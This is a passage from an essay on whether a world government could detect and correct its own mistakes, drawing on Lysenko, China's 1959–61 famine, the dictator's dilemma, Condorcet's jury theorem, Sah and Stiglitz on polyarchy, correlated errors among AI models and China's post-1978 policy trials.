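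Regions cannot easily experiment with the central army or courts, because all regions share them. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity, for example by using evolutionary algorithms, if this helped it reach its goals. Diversity chosen for that reason would not test the goals themselves.

**Historical records**, unlike regions, describe life without a world government, and they cover thousands of years of it. But after two centuries nobody would remember an independent state. Citizens would have only documents, and officials could say with some justification that old evidence about states with petrol engines and paper ballots no longer applied. Deng, by contrast, had lived in France as a young man. The Wilson Center's *Seeking Truth from Facts* observes that when he returned in 1975, he could compare the country with his memories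 from fifty years earlier.

Whoever controls the documents can also revise their meaning. The Soviet Union had a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko until the mid-1980s. In 2014 a Russian Ministry of Culture programme supported the publication of a book that portrayed him as a great scientist who had saved the country from famine. Such revision would be harder if many independent groups held complete copies of the archives, though people might still not read them.

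Forecasts can expose a failing policy even when there is nothing to compare it with. Lysenko promised Stalin a yield of 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare, when the usual yield was 700 to 800. If someone independent had recorded his promises and measured the crops, his failures would have been difficult to explain away with new promises. He might still have blamed saboteurs, as he did in the 1930s.

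A forecast about an alternative that is never tried is much harder to score. If experts predict that harvests would rise under another policy, and the government never adopts it, nobody finds out whether they were right. The same problem affects the betting markets in Hanson's futarchy, where bets on a rejected policy are normally void. A forecast of how people would fare without a world government would remain untested as long as that government lasted.

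**Simulations** can represent any order, including one with no centre, but their results depend on assumptions about how people behave, which need evidence from real societies. Chen and Yang used a model to extend their experimental results to a whole student population, and they warn that it leaves out other possible effects of wider access, such as a government response. Modellers inside a singleton would have to extrapolate much further, from people who had always lived under one authority to people who lived under many. Rival teams with the same data could catch a rigged model, but they too would have no observations of such people.

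## Getting bad news to the centre

Comparison regions and recorded forecasts help only if honest results reach the people who can act on them. In a large government, those results pass through several levels of officials, who each have a career to protect. If a commune, a county, a prefecture and a province each inflate the harvest figure they pass on by only 10 percent, the central government will believe that the harvest is 46 percent bigger than it is.

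In 2022, Luis Martínez compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of growth in their night-time lights, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about a third. Some of this is probably propaganda by rulers who know the real numbers, so the size of the overstatement is an imperfect guide to how badly informed rulers are.

### Rulers who cannot tell support from fear

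Citizens hide things from rulers too. Wintrobe (2001), an economist who studies autocracy, calls every dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has the "dictator's dilemma". As people fear him more, they tell him less, and he has more reason to fear them.

Timur Kuran's term for the citizens' side of this is preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private one. He used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. For example, in a group of ten people who all dislike their government, one will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine. Only the first person protests. But if one of the next two becomes slightly braver and will join a single protester, all ten end up protesting.

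Neither the ruler nor his opponents get a gradual warning. In *Now out of Never*, his later article on Eastern Europe in 1989, Kuran argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves. He told the magazine Persuasion that a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin said to an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, ask whether repression makes rulers less secure. In their model a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and they are more likely to cheer an unpopular one as well when the regime is more repressive. The ruler then decides whether to call out his security forces, which is easier in a more repressive state. He falls only if he is unpopular,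 the opposition challenges him and he has not called out the security forces.

Suppose a ruler starts with a 40 percent chance of being popular. In a mild regime, where people would cheer an unpopular ruler one time in ten, cheering raises that chance to 87 percent. In a regime where frightened people would cheer an unpopular ruler nine times in ten, it raises the chance to only 43 percent. In the most repressive regimes, the ruler therefore ignores the cheering and calls out his forces every time. At middling levels of repression, he may gamble that the support is real. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist leader, seems to have believed he was popular when he addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

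In this model, a ruler who is repressive enough can stay safe without knowing that people are discontented, so Wintrobe's dilemma does not necessarily make repression defeat itself eventually. A world ruler could do the same, and such a ruler may also not know that people are hungry.

### China's famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country and merge its farms into communes within a few years. Local officials competed to report record crops. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959, and much later settled on 200 million.

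Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that the usual explanation, that the state took too much grain because it believed these reports, cannot fully explain the famine. They estimate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day. The average needed to keep people alive, allowing for children and the old, was about 804. There was enough food, but it was in the wrong places. Death rates were also, unexpectedly, higher in regions that produced more food per head.

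Because officials had falsified so many figures, Meng and colleagues also estimated harvests from weather, soil and other data that nobody was likely to have manipulated. They used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties. Counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors from the famine years, which fits the pattern in the death rates.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to the way the state set its quotas. It fixed each region's deliveries in advance, aiming to take almost everything beyond what farmers needed for food and seed. Since officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, the quotas were based on harvests at least two years old. The researchers illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. One year in five, the harvest is 20 percent below normal. The planners set deliveries so that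 all three places eat equally well on average, and don't adjust the deliveries when the harvest is poor.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the best farming region goes hungry, although the country has 336 tons and needs 300. If the planners could see the harvest and adjust the deliveries, each place could have 112 tons.

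Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that rigid quotas of this kind account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. The rest would be due to other causes, such as the zeal of provincial leaders. Inflated reports would have made the quotas worse by leading planners to expect a larger harvest.

The quotas were deliberately rigid because local officials had often under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves. A quota that did not depend on this year's report gave them less reason to lie about this year's crop, but it also made an honest report useless. When villagers had no grain, Mao and his supporters could suspect them of hiding it.

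Other channels for bad news had closed as well. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the government's statisticians. Mao had cut meetings of the Standing Committee, the seven or so men who made nearly all decisions about procurement, from twice a week to six times a year. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, voiced his fears to the leadership in July 1959. Mao dismissed him, and the state collected the autumn quotas anyway. It did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, by which time a large share of the famine's victims had already died.

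In 1961 the government finally ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It ran down 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. It also cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent in 1965. It corrected its policy without admitting the error, telling the public that bad weather and corrupt local officials were to blame. A world government could move food between regions but could not import any from outside, so it would depend more heavily on its reserves.

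### Whether a free press prevents famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early enough to alert the government, and voters and opposition parties punish it for ignoring the problem. Sen mainly compared China with India, which had serious food shortages after independence in 1947 but nothing like the Chinese famine.

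Critics have cited exceptions. People died in food crises under elected governments in the Indian states of Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in 1972–73, in Malawi in 2002, and in Niger in 2005. These crises were far smaller than China's. Sen's claim covers only "substantial" famines, which allows for these exceptions but also makes the claim harder to refute.

Ireland in the 1840s is a more worrying case for a world government. It does not refute Sen, because Ireland was neither independent nor very democratic. But Ireland had seats in the British Parliament, and newspapers reported the famine at length, so politicians in London knew about it. About a million people died anyway. Few of the starving could vote, and many politicians believed that generous relief would do harm. A remote region with a small share of the seats in a world parliament could find itself in a similar position.

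A free press is also better at reporting sudden disasters than slow ones. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as the Chinese famine had caused. Indian newspapers reported much less on these deaths because they happened every year.

### Whether a ruler without rivals would want to know

Some autocrats allow fairly free media because journalists help them govern. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). A dictator needs competent officials, and he can't reward or dismiss them sensibly without knowing how well they perform. Independent media supply that information, but they also inform citizens, which makes a revolt more likely. Oil makes censorship more attractive because the revenue arrives even if officials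 are incompetent, and because the dictator has more to lose in a revolt. The paper's data fit this account. Media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones, even with controls for lasting differences between countries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that free media improve the work of a ruler's officials and so bring him 10 units of extra revenue a year. They also raise his yearly risk of losing office by two percentage points. If the office is worth 300 units to him, the expected loss is 6 units a year, so he gains by allowing free media. If oil makes the office worth 800, the expected loss is 16, so he censors them.

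Egorov and colleagues did not apply the model to a world state, so this extension is an inference. Competent officials are valuable partly because they help a ruler compete with other states. If half of the 10 units came from this, a ruler without rivals would gain 5 from a free press and lose 6, so he would close the newspapers. His office would also be worth more, because no one else would hold a similar one. But rebels would have no foreign backers, which would make a free press less dangerous to him, and he would still want revenue. His incentive to tolerate journalists would probably weaken but not disappear.

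Pressure from citizens might survive too. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) argues that people judge a dictator's competence partly by their own living standards, and overthrow him if they conclude he is incompetent. But people under a world government would have no other countries for comparison, so they would find it harder to tell bad government from bad luck.

### Hayek's knowledge problem and AI

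Even honest officials could not tell the centre everything it needs to know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is about particular places and moments. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know why.

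Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010) called an early version of the famine paper "a very good applied study of Mises and Hayek". (Ludwig von Mises had made a related argument against central planning.) The description is only partly right, because the planners of 1959 lacked a fact that anyone with scales could have found, the weight of the harvest. Satellites and AI could now estimate it within weeks, provided nobody between the instruments and the centre altered the results.

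Other knowledge is harder to collect. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes aggregating information (combining what people have already revealed) from eliciting it (getting them to reveal it). Computers have made aggregation much easier, and capable AI may make it easier still. But much economic knowledge is tacit, so people cannot put it into words. A commuter may not know how much a shorter journey is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats at different rents. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib take from Hayek's later work, the information does not exist until she chooses.

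AI may be able to find out more than this suggests. It could infer people's tastes from their behaviour, or offer them choices at different prices and see what they pick, though that would be close to running a market. AI surveillance might also uncover political opinions, but people who knew they were being watched would have more reason to hide them.

A world government does not have to plan its economy, and Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation that spans many planets and keeps its markets. Hayek's argument therefore counts more against central planning than against world government.

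### Safeguards and how they fail

The designers of a world government could set up a statistics office with its own budget and a director whom ministers cannot dismiss. These protections fail if the government takes over the office anyway. Argentina's government replaced key staff at its statistics institute in 2007, and for years afterwards official inflation was roughly half what private economists estimated. The government fined some of those economists for publishing their figures. Several provinces kept publishing higher figures than the national institute, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina. A world government would have no outside body to censure it, but its regions could keep their own statistics offices.

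The law could also protect people from being dismissed or prosecuted for reporting failures. Peng had no such protection, and after his fall the party hunted for others who shared his doubts, which gave local leaders even more reason to promise big harvests. Formal protection may fail, however. Imperial China employed censors whose duties included criticising the emperor, and some emperors flogged or executed them for it. Even where critics are safe, leaders can learn to ignore them, particularly those whose job is to criticise.

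Audits are harder to ignore if the law fixes their dates and requires auditors to publish the results. It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. But the factories had a regulator above them, whereas the auditors of a world government would need records from the officials they were auditing. Even if the government couldn't cancel an audit, it might withhold the records or delay them until the findings were out of date.

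Accurate news also does not oblige anyone to act, so a designer might write rules that require a response once certain warning signs appear. From the 1880s, British India had famine codes that told officials which signs to watch for and what relief to provide once they had declared a famine. In 1943 the government of Bengal never made the declaration, which would have committed it to rations it did not think it could supply, and two to three million people died.

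## Preventing the same error everywhere

Honest reports help a government undo a mistake, but the damage done before then depends on how many places make the mistake at once. If one region plants a crop that fails, the others can send it food and show it what grew better. They have no food to send if they all planted the same crop because one ministry told them to. This is a correlated error, a mistake made in many places at once because the decisions share a source.

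### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error makes another's no more or less likely. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

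The theorem supports deciding together, in a world parliament as well as in a jury. Suppose 101 regions face the same question and each government has a 60 percent chance of answering it correctly. If each acts on its own answer, about 40 of them will go wrong. If they vote and all adopt the majority's answer, an average of about two per vote will go wrong. But in any single vote the regions are either all right or all wrong, and in the one vote in fifty when they are all wrong, no region is left to show the others a better result.

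Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. Voters who have never met may have read the same misleading report or learned the same theory at school. Adding voters doesn't correct errors that come from shared evidence. If that evidence misleads most voters one time in ten, even a majority of billions will be wrong about one time in ten.

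Even slight dependence between voters can make a majority much less accurate. Suppose that an opinion leader and each voter, judging alone, are right 60 percent of the time, but each voter copies the leader with probability π. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) shows that the correlation between any two votes is then π². If voters copy the leader one time in five, the correlation is only 0.04, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 101 voters falls from 98 percent to about 74 percent. The majority is almost certain to be right when the leader is right, but when the leader is wrong, each voter's chance of being right drops to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, and the majority is usually wrong.

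Adding voters now makes the majority less accurate. With 1,001 voters it is right about 64 percent of the time, and as more are added its accuracy falls toward 60 percent, the same as the leader's alone. For these numbers, the threshold in Karge's paper is one in six. A large enough crowd still outvotes a mistaken leader if voters copy the leader less often than that.

Negative correlation between voters' errors helps, though *Jury Theorems* describes it as rare. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes how Krishna Ladha worked out its effect in 1992. If people in different groups tend to make different mistakes, one group's errors cancel another's, and the majority's judgment can improve even when some voters are badly informed. A world government might get a little of this benefit by putting economists from rival schools on the same committee.

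### Ten regions and one shared decision

Now suppose that regions keep their own policies. There are ten, and each errs with probability 0.2. With probability r they all copy one decision, which is wrong just as often as any region's own. Otherwise they decide independently. The chance that all ten err is

0.2r + (1 − r) × 0.2¹⁰

| r | All ten wrong | Some right, some wrong | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
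| 0 | about 1 in 10 million | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 80% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

On average, two regions err whatever the value of r. Copying clusters the errors without adding to them, so complete success and complete failure both become more likely. It eliminates the mixed outcomes, in which a region that chose badly can look at one that chose well.

Even a little copying makes total failure much more likely. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the chance of total failure by nearly 200,000, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the chance only by ten. Adding regions doesn't help much when r is 0.1, because even with a hundred regions the chance of total failure is still 2 percent. So before creating more regions, a designer should look for sources that the existing ones already share, such as a single seed supplier or one forecasting model used in every finance ministry.

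It also matters whether regions copy the centre together or separately. Suppose each region decides for itself whether to follow the centre's advice, and does so half the time. For all ten to fail, the advice must be wrong and every region must either follow it or go wrong alone. The chance of this is about 0.12 percent, and the correlation between any two regions is 0.25. If all ten instead copied the centre together a quarter of the time, the correlation would be the same but the chance of total failure would be 5 percent. A 2010 paper by Serguei Kaniovski, discussed in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, makes the general point that groups of voters with identical correlations between pairs can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. A designer who measured only the correlation between pairs of regions could badly misjudge the chance that all of them fail.

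The centre's advice may be better than the regions' own judgement. If it is wrong only 2 percent of the time, regions that always follow it will make 0.2 errors in total on average, compared with 1.1 if they follow it half the time. But following it half the time reduces the chance of a total failure from 2 percent to about 0.01 percent. That reduction is probably worth the extra errors when choosing staple crops, but not when designing tax forms.

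### Who has to approve

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how the arrangement of fallible decision-makers changes the mistakes they make together. They compared hierarchies with what they called polyarchies. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one level and the level above it both approve. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project on their own, so an inventor whom one bank turns away can try another.

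Suppose each screener passes 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and that screeners judge independently.

| Approval rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 96% | 51% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% |

The hierarchy blocks more bad projects than the polyarchy, but also more good ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose there are a hundred proposals, half of them good, and that a good project gains one unit and a bad one loses one. The hierarchy comes out 27.5 units ahead and the polyarchy 22.5. But if people can spot bad projects early and cancel them, so that each loses only half a unit, the polyarchy comes out ahead by about 35 to 30. A government that is good at reversing its mistakes can therefore let more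 people try things without permission.

The majority of three does better than a single screener on both counts, but it requires more evaluations. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses this trade-off and works out the best committee size and how many members should have to agree.

Every row below the first depends on the officials judging independently. If the second official always endorses the first one's decision, both two-person arrangements perform the same as a single screener, and the second salary is wasted. Officials who owe their jobs to the same president and trained at the same academy are likely to drift toward endorsing each other's decisions.

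Centralisation also makes the quality of officials less steady. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, modelled the appointment of managers and found that managerial quality varied more over time in a more centralised system. The ability of the person at the top affects appointments throughout the system, for better or worse. In a divided world, good and bad leaders hold power at the same time, so people can compare them.

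### When one failure is enough

A divided world is a large polyarchy. If ten states each judge projects as well as the screeners above, a bad project has a 97 percent chance of winning approval in at least one of them. The world can tolerate a foolish school curriculum in one state as part of finding out what works, but one state's approval of an engineered virus would be a catastrophe.

Suppose each of ten powers independently has a 1 percent chance per decade of causing a worldwide disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. An equally careful single authority with sole control over the dangerous technology would reduce the risk to 1 percent. Even if its risk were nine times as high, it would still be slightly safer than the ten together. Copying, which was harmful in the earlier example, would help here, because ten powers that all followed one decision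 would also face a total risk of 1 percent.

Good intentions don't remove the problem. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen. The person who most overestimates the benefit acts first, and the result affects everyone. The more people who could act, the larger the worst overestimate is likely to be.

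The comparison understates the risk from a single authority in two ways. First, it assumes that the authority takes the capability away from everyone else. If two of the old powers secretly keep theirs, there are three possible sources of disaster and the risk is about 3 percent. Second, it leaves out mistakes that a world government could make but no state has the reach to make, such as ordering everyone on Earth to take a vaccine with a delayed and fatal side effect.

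Independence suits errors whose damage stays in one place, shows up within a few years and can be undone. Most errors in teaching, farming, housing and tax policy are like this. Central control suits errors that spread everywhere and cannot be reversed, such as the release of a pathogen, a nuclear war, or the invention of what Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Some policies move from the first group to the second as their use grows. Spraying a pesticide, for example, may be a local matter in one valley but become a global one once the pesticide reaches the sea.

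Even for the dangerous category, the power to forbid is safer than the power to compel, because wrongly forbidding a technology deprives the world of its benefits, while wrongly imposing a dangerous one may kill people everywhere. So a constitution could require both the region and the centre to approve a hazardous project, and require the centre to get the approval of a body it doesn't control before imposing anything on the whole world. With the screeners' numbers, requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the share of bad projects that pass from 30 to 9 percent, but it blocks 36 percent of the good ones. Because nobody tries the blocked projects, people can't see what they lost. Small trials could supply some of the missing evidence for technologies that people can contain.

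### Searching in parallel

Independent regions can also find better policies than one government would find alone. *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) models federations whose members search for policies at the same time and then combine what they have learned. As problems got harder in the model, the advantage of searching this way first grew and then shrank, plausibly because a single searcher can solve an easy problem and even many searchers may find nothing worth combining on a very hard one.

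A group of searchers may find better solutions when each member sees the work of fewer others. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a hundred searchers working on a complicated problem. Each copied the best solution among its contacts if that beat its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. When everyone had many contacts, solutions improved quickly, but the group soon settled on the same decent answer. Groups with fewer contacts improved more slowly but ended up with better answers, because different approaches lasted long enough for someone to refine them.

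Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found something similar in a model of science. In his simplest example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, which everyone understands, and a new one that is actually better. Two of them test the new treatment because they think it is probably better, with 51 and 66 percent confidence. Both get mildly misleading results, which would happen 16 percent of the time. If all four share their findings, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls to 46 percent. All four then work on the old treatment, which reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56 percent confident and would have tested the new treatment again.

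Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each network 10,000 times. Groups in which researchers heard only from their two neighbours on a circle found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, a fully connected group of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable sparse group to drop it by the next round. The circle groups took much longer, though, because good results also spread slowly in sparse groups.

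*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reran models like Zollman's with other settings and found that the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. The benefit appears mainly when learning is hard because there are few researchers, samples are small, or the treatments differ little. Zollman's paper is therefore a poor reason to keep regions from seeing one another's results. In his example, the damage came when everyone stopped testing. A rule requiring two regions to continue an unpopular trial for a fixed number of years would prevent that without hiding any data.

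An experiment with people had a similar result. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave groups of sixteen a complex problem and varied who could communicate with whom. Dense clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but propose a narrower range of theories. A world government could publish every region's harvest figures and still pay rival institutes to interpret them.

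Regions that are free to experiment may not do so. Suppose a trial costs 3 units and has an even chance of finding a policy worth 4 units to each of ten regions. A region that runs the trial spends 3 units for an expected benefit of 2, so each waits for another to run it, although the ten together could expect a net gain of 17. Strumpf, in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that because local governments ignore what others would learn from them, a central government innovates more when the localities are numerous or alike. A central government can pay for trials that no region would run for itself, as China's central government has done.

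Regions may also choose the wrong trials. In the model in Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2012), a district that doesn't want its neighbour to free-ride picks an experiment the neighbour will find less attractive. The more alike the districts are, the more they distort their choices. If the centre instead promises to impose one policy on everyone afterwards, districts may compete to develop something the median voter would like. This improves the trials, but once the centre has imposed the winner, any flaw in it affects every district at once.

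### Advice from the same AI

Ten separate regional governments could still make the same mistakes if they all relied on the same AI system for advice. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. Measurements suggest that buying systems from different companies would help less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 AI models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, to avoid counting agreement on correct answers. On one set of questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other set, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors,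 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. A well-written wrong answer can mislead people as well as models, so random choice is a low baseline for comparison. Tests of this kind also contain questions where the answer key is wrong, and two capable models that give the same answer to such a question may both be right. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared error.

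The pattern has nevertheless recurred with other tests and newer models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of those, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, all but one did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent. Weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, but in Condorcet's two-option setting, a majority of fifteen independent voters who were each right only 75 percent of the time would be right about 98 percent of the time.

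Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which closely resembles the case of the ten regions. Twenty firms filling the same job each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake, but an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low had little chance of an interview at another firm.

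Copies of a single system would be even closer to the case where r is 1. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fan Wu and others, which found that the programs one model wrote varied less than the programs it had learned from, and that changing its settings or instructions did not restore the variety. Ten ministries using copies of one system could all get the same bad advice about wheat, even if they gave their copies different names and briefings.

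Using one AI to check another has a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it marked an error as correct whenever it had made the same error. It therefore overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A world government that used one AI to audit its AI advisers would tend to miss the mistakes that the auditor and advisers shared. It would do better to check the advisers' past predictions against measured harvests or deaths, and to have some regions make their own forecasts before seeing the AI's.

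## Running policy trials from the centre: China since 1978

Regions that set their own policies will sometimes find better ones, but these stay local unless someone notices them and helps them spread. China's central government has tried to organise both the discovery and the spread for more than forty years. Its record is the closest thing to a full-scale test of what a world government might do, because more than a fifth of humanity lived in China in 1980, under one party that allowed no rival.

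The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann named the method "experimentation under hierarchy", meaning local policy trials that a central authority permits, judges and then spreads or stops. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), he applies the idea to China's state-owned enterprises. People with a stake in the old system resisted reform, and successive trials let reformers change the rules gradually.

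### From one point to the whole surface

Chinese officials describe the method as going "from point to surface". A typical trial runs like this:

1. A local government tries something new, or a ministry chooses places to test an idea of its own.
2. A senior politician protects the trial from its opponents.
3. If the results look good, the centre declares one or more sites a model and promotes their methods elsewhere.
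4. More places join, often in several waves.
5. The centre makes the policy national, sometimes by law, or stops expanding it.

In Heilmann's account, as *Institutionalized trial and error* restates it, most trials begin with local officials who face a pressing problem or want promotion.

The Communist Party worked this way before it governed the whole country. In the 1940s it could not carry out land reform everywhere at once, so it started in a few regions and adapted the policy as it went. Until the late 1970s, though, in most trials the leadership asked localities to copy a model it had already chosen. Later trials were more open-ended.

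When a trial fails, the centre usually stops adding sites rather than cancelling it. This spares officials embarrassment and may make them more willing to experiment, but it leaves other regions without a clear public record of what didn't work.

### Household farming and the special economic zones

Under Mao's communes, farmers worked collective land and shared the proceeds. Household farming gave each family its own plot and let it keep whatever it grew beyond the state's quota. Anhui, one of the provinces that suffered most in the famine, tried a version in 1961. Mao condemned it the following year, and the province went back to collective farming because of his opposition, not because of the harvest.

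After Mao's death the same province tried again. The party leadership banned household farming in December 1978 and again in September 1979, but Wan Li, who ran Anhui, and Zhao Ziyang, who ran Sichuan, let villages continue because they were growing more food. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2025) traces the reform through local gazetteers, which record each county's main events month by month. About 10 percent of counties had begun household farming in 1978. In September 1980 the centre allowed it in poor and remote areas and wherever it was already working, and by the end of that year nearly 70 percent of counties had started. The leadership endorsed it nationwide in 1982, when few counties had yet to adopt it.

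A county counts as having started once its gazetteer records a single relevant event, so these figures overstate how many villages had changed. Even so, agricultural productivity grew by 5.6 percent a year from 1978 to 1984. The studies cited by Chen and colleagues attribute most of this growth to household farming, though the state had also begun paying more for crops.

The special economic zones had support from the top almost from the beginning. Guangdong's leaders asked in 1979 for more freedom to deal with foreign business, Deng Xiaoping backed them, and in 1980 the government approved four zones: Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou in Guangdong, and Xiamen in neighbouring Fujian. Foreign firms in the zones paid lower taxes and could hire workers on contracts, which state enterprises elsewhere could not normally do. Conservatives compared the zones to the enclaves that foreign powers had once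 held on the Chinese coast. Deng visited in 1984 and praised them, and the government opened fourteen more coastal cities that year. The government endorsed the approach nationwide in 1992, after Deng toured the south again to revive the reforms.

Farmers and provincial leaders spread household farming before the centre agreed to it, while the zones could hardly have existed without the centre's permission. On Chen and colleagues' index of how far a reform came from below, household farming scores 3.0, the highest of 25 major reforms, and the zones score −0.8. The lowest score, −2.9, is for a 1994 reform that gave the central government a bigger share of taxes. The centre took about seven years on average to go from partial consent to nationwide endorsement, but two years for household farming and twelve for the zones.

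### Why defenders think it worked

A trial is informative only if a region can change one thing without disrupting everything else. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, explain China's advantage by comparing two ways of organising a large enterprise. In an M-form (multidivisional) organisation, each division is nearly self-contained, like a Chinese province with its own farms, factories, banks and planners. In a U-form (unitary) organisation, each division does one kind of work for the whole enterprise, like a Soviet ministry running one industry nationwide.

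Suppose a Soviet province had wanted to try a new way of pricing tractors. Its tractor plant answered to one ministry in Moscow and its steel supplier to another, so the trial would have needed the agreement of both, and a failure could have interrupted deliveries thousands of kilometres away. A Chinese province controlled more of the plants and suppliers involved, so it could run the trial alone, and the damage from a failure mostly stayed within the province. However, this regional structure, known as the M-form, gains less from specialisation and is worse at making the same kind of work compatible across regions.

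There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In recent decades several Chinese ministries have taken direct control of their local branches, which moves them towards the U-form. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) found that these ministries ran significantly fewer trials afterwards.

Many proposals would build a world government out of agencies that each handle one subject, such as health, aviation or trade. Under that structure, a world health ministry and a world education ministry would find it hard to test a school meals programme in one region. The test would be much easier in a world order made of regions that each had nearly all the functions of a government.

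Defenders also point to how China promotes its officials. Chenggang Xu, one of the economists behind the M-form model, stresses that the centre gave regions wide control over their economies but kept control over who ran the regions. A mayor who wanted promotion had a reason to produce growth, and trying a new policy was one way to do it. Wang and Yang estimate that officials who took part in a successful trial had a 22 percent higher chance of promotion, while those who took part in a failed one had no such advantage.

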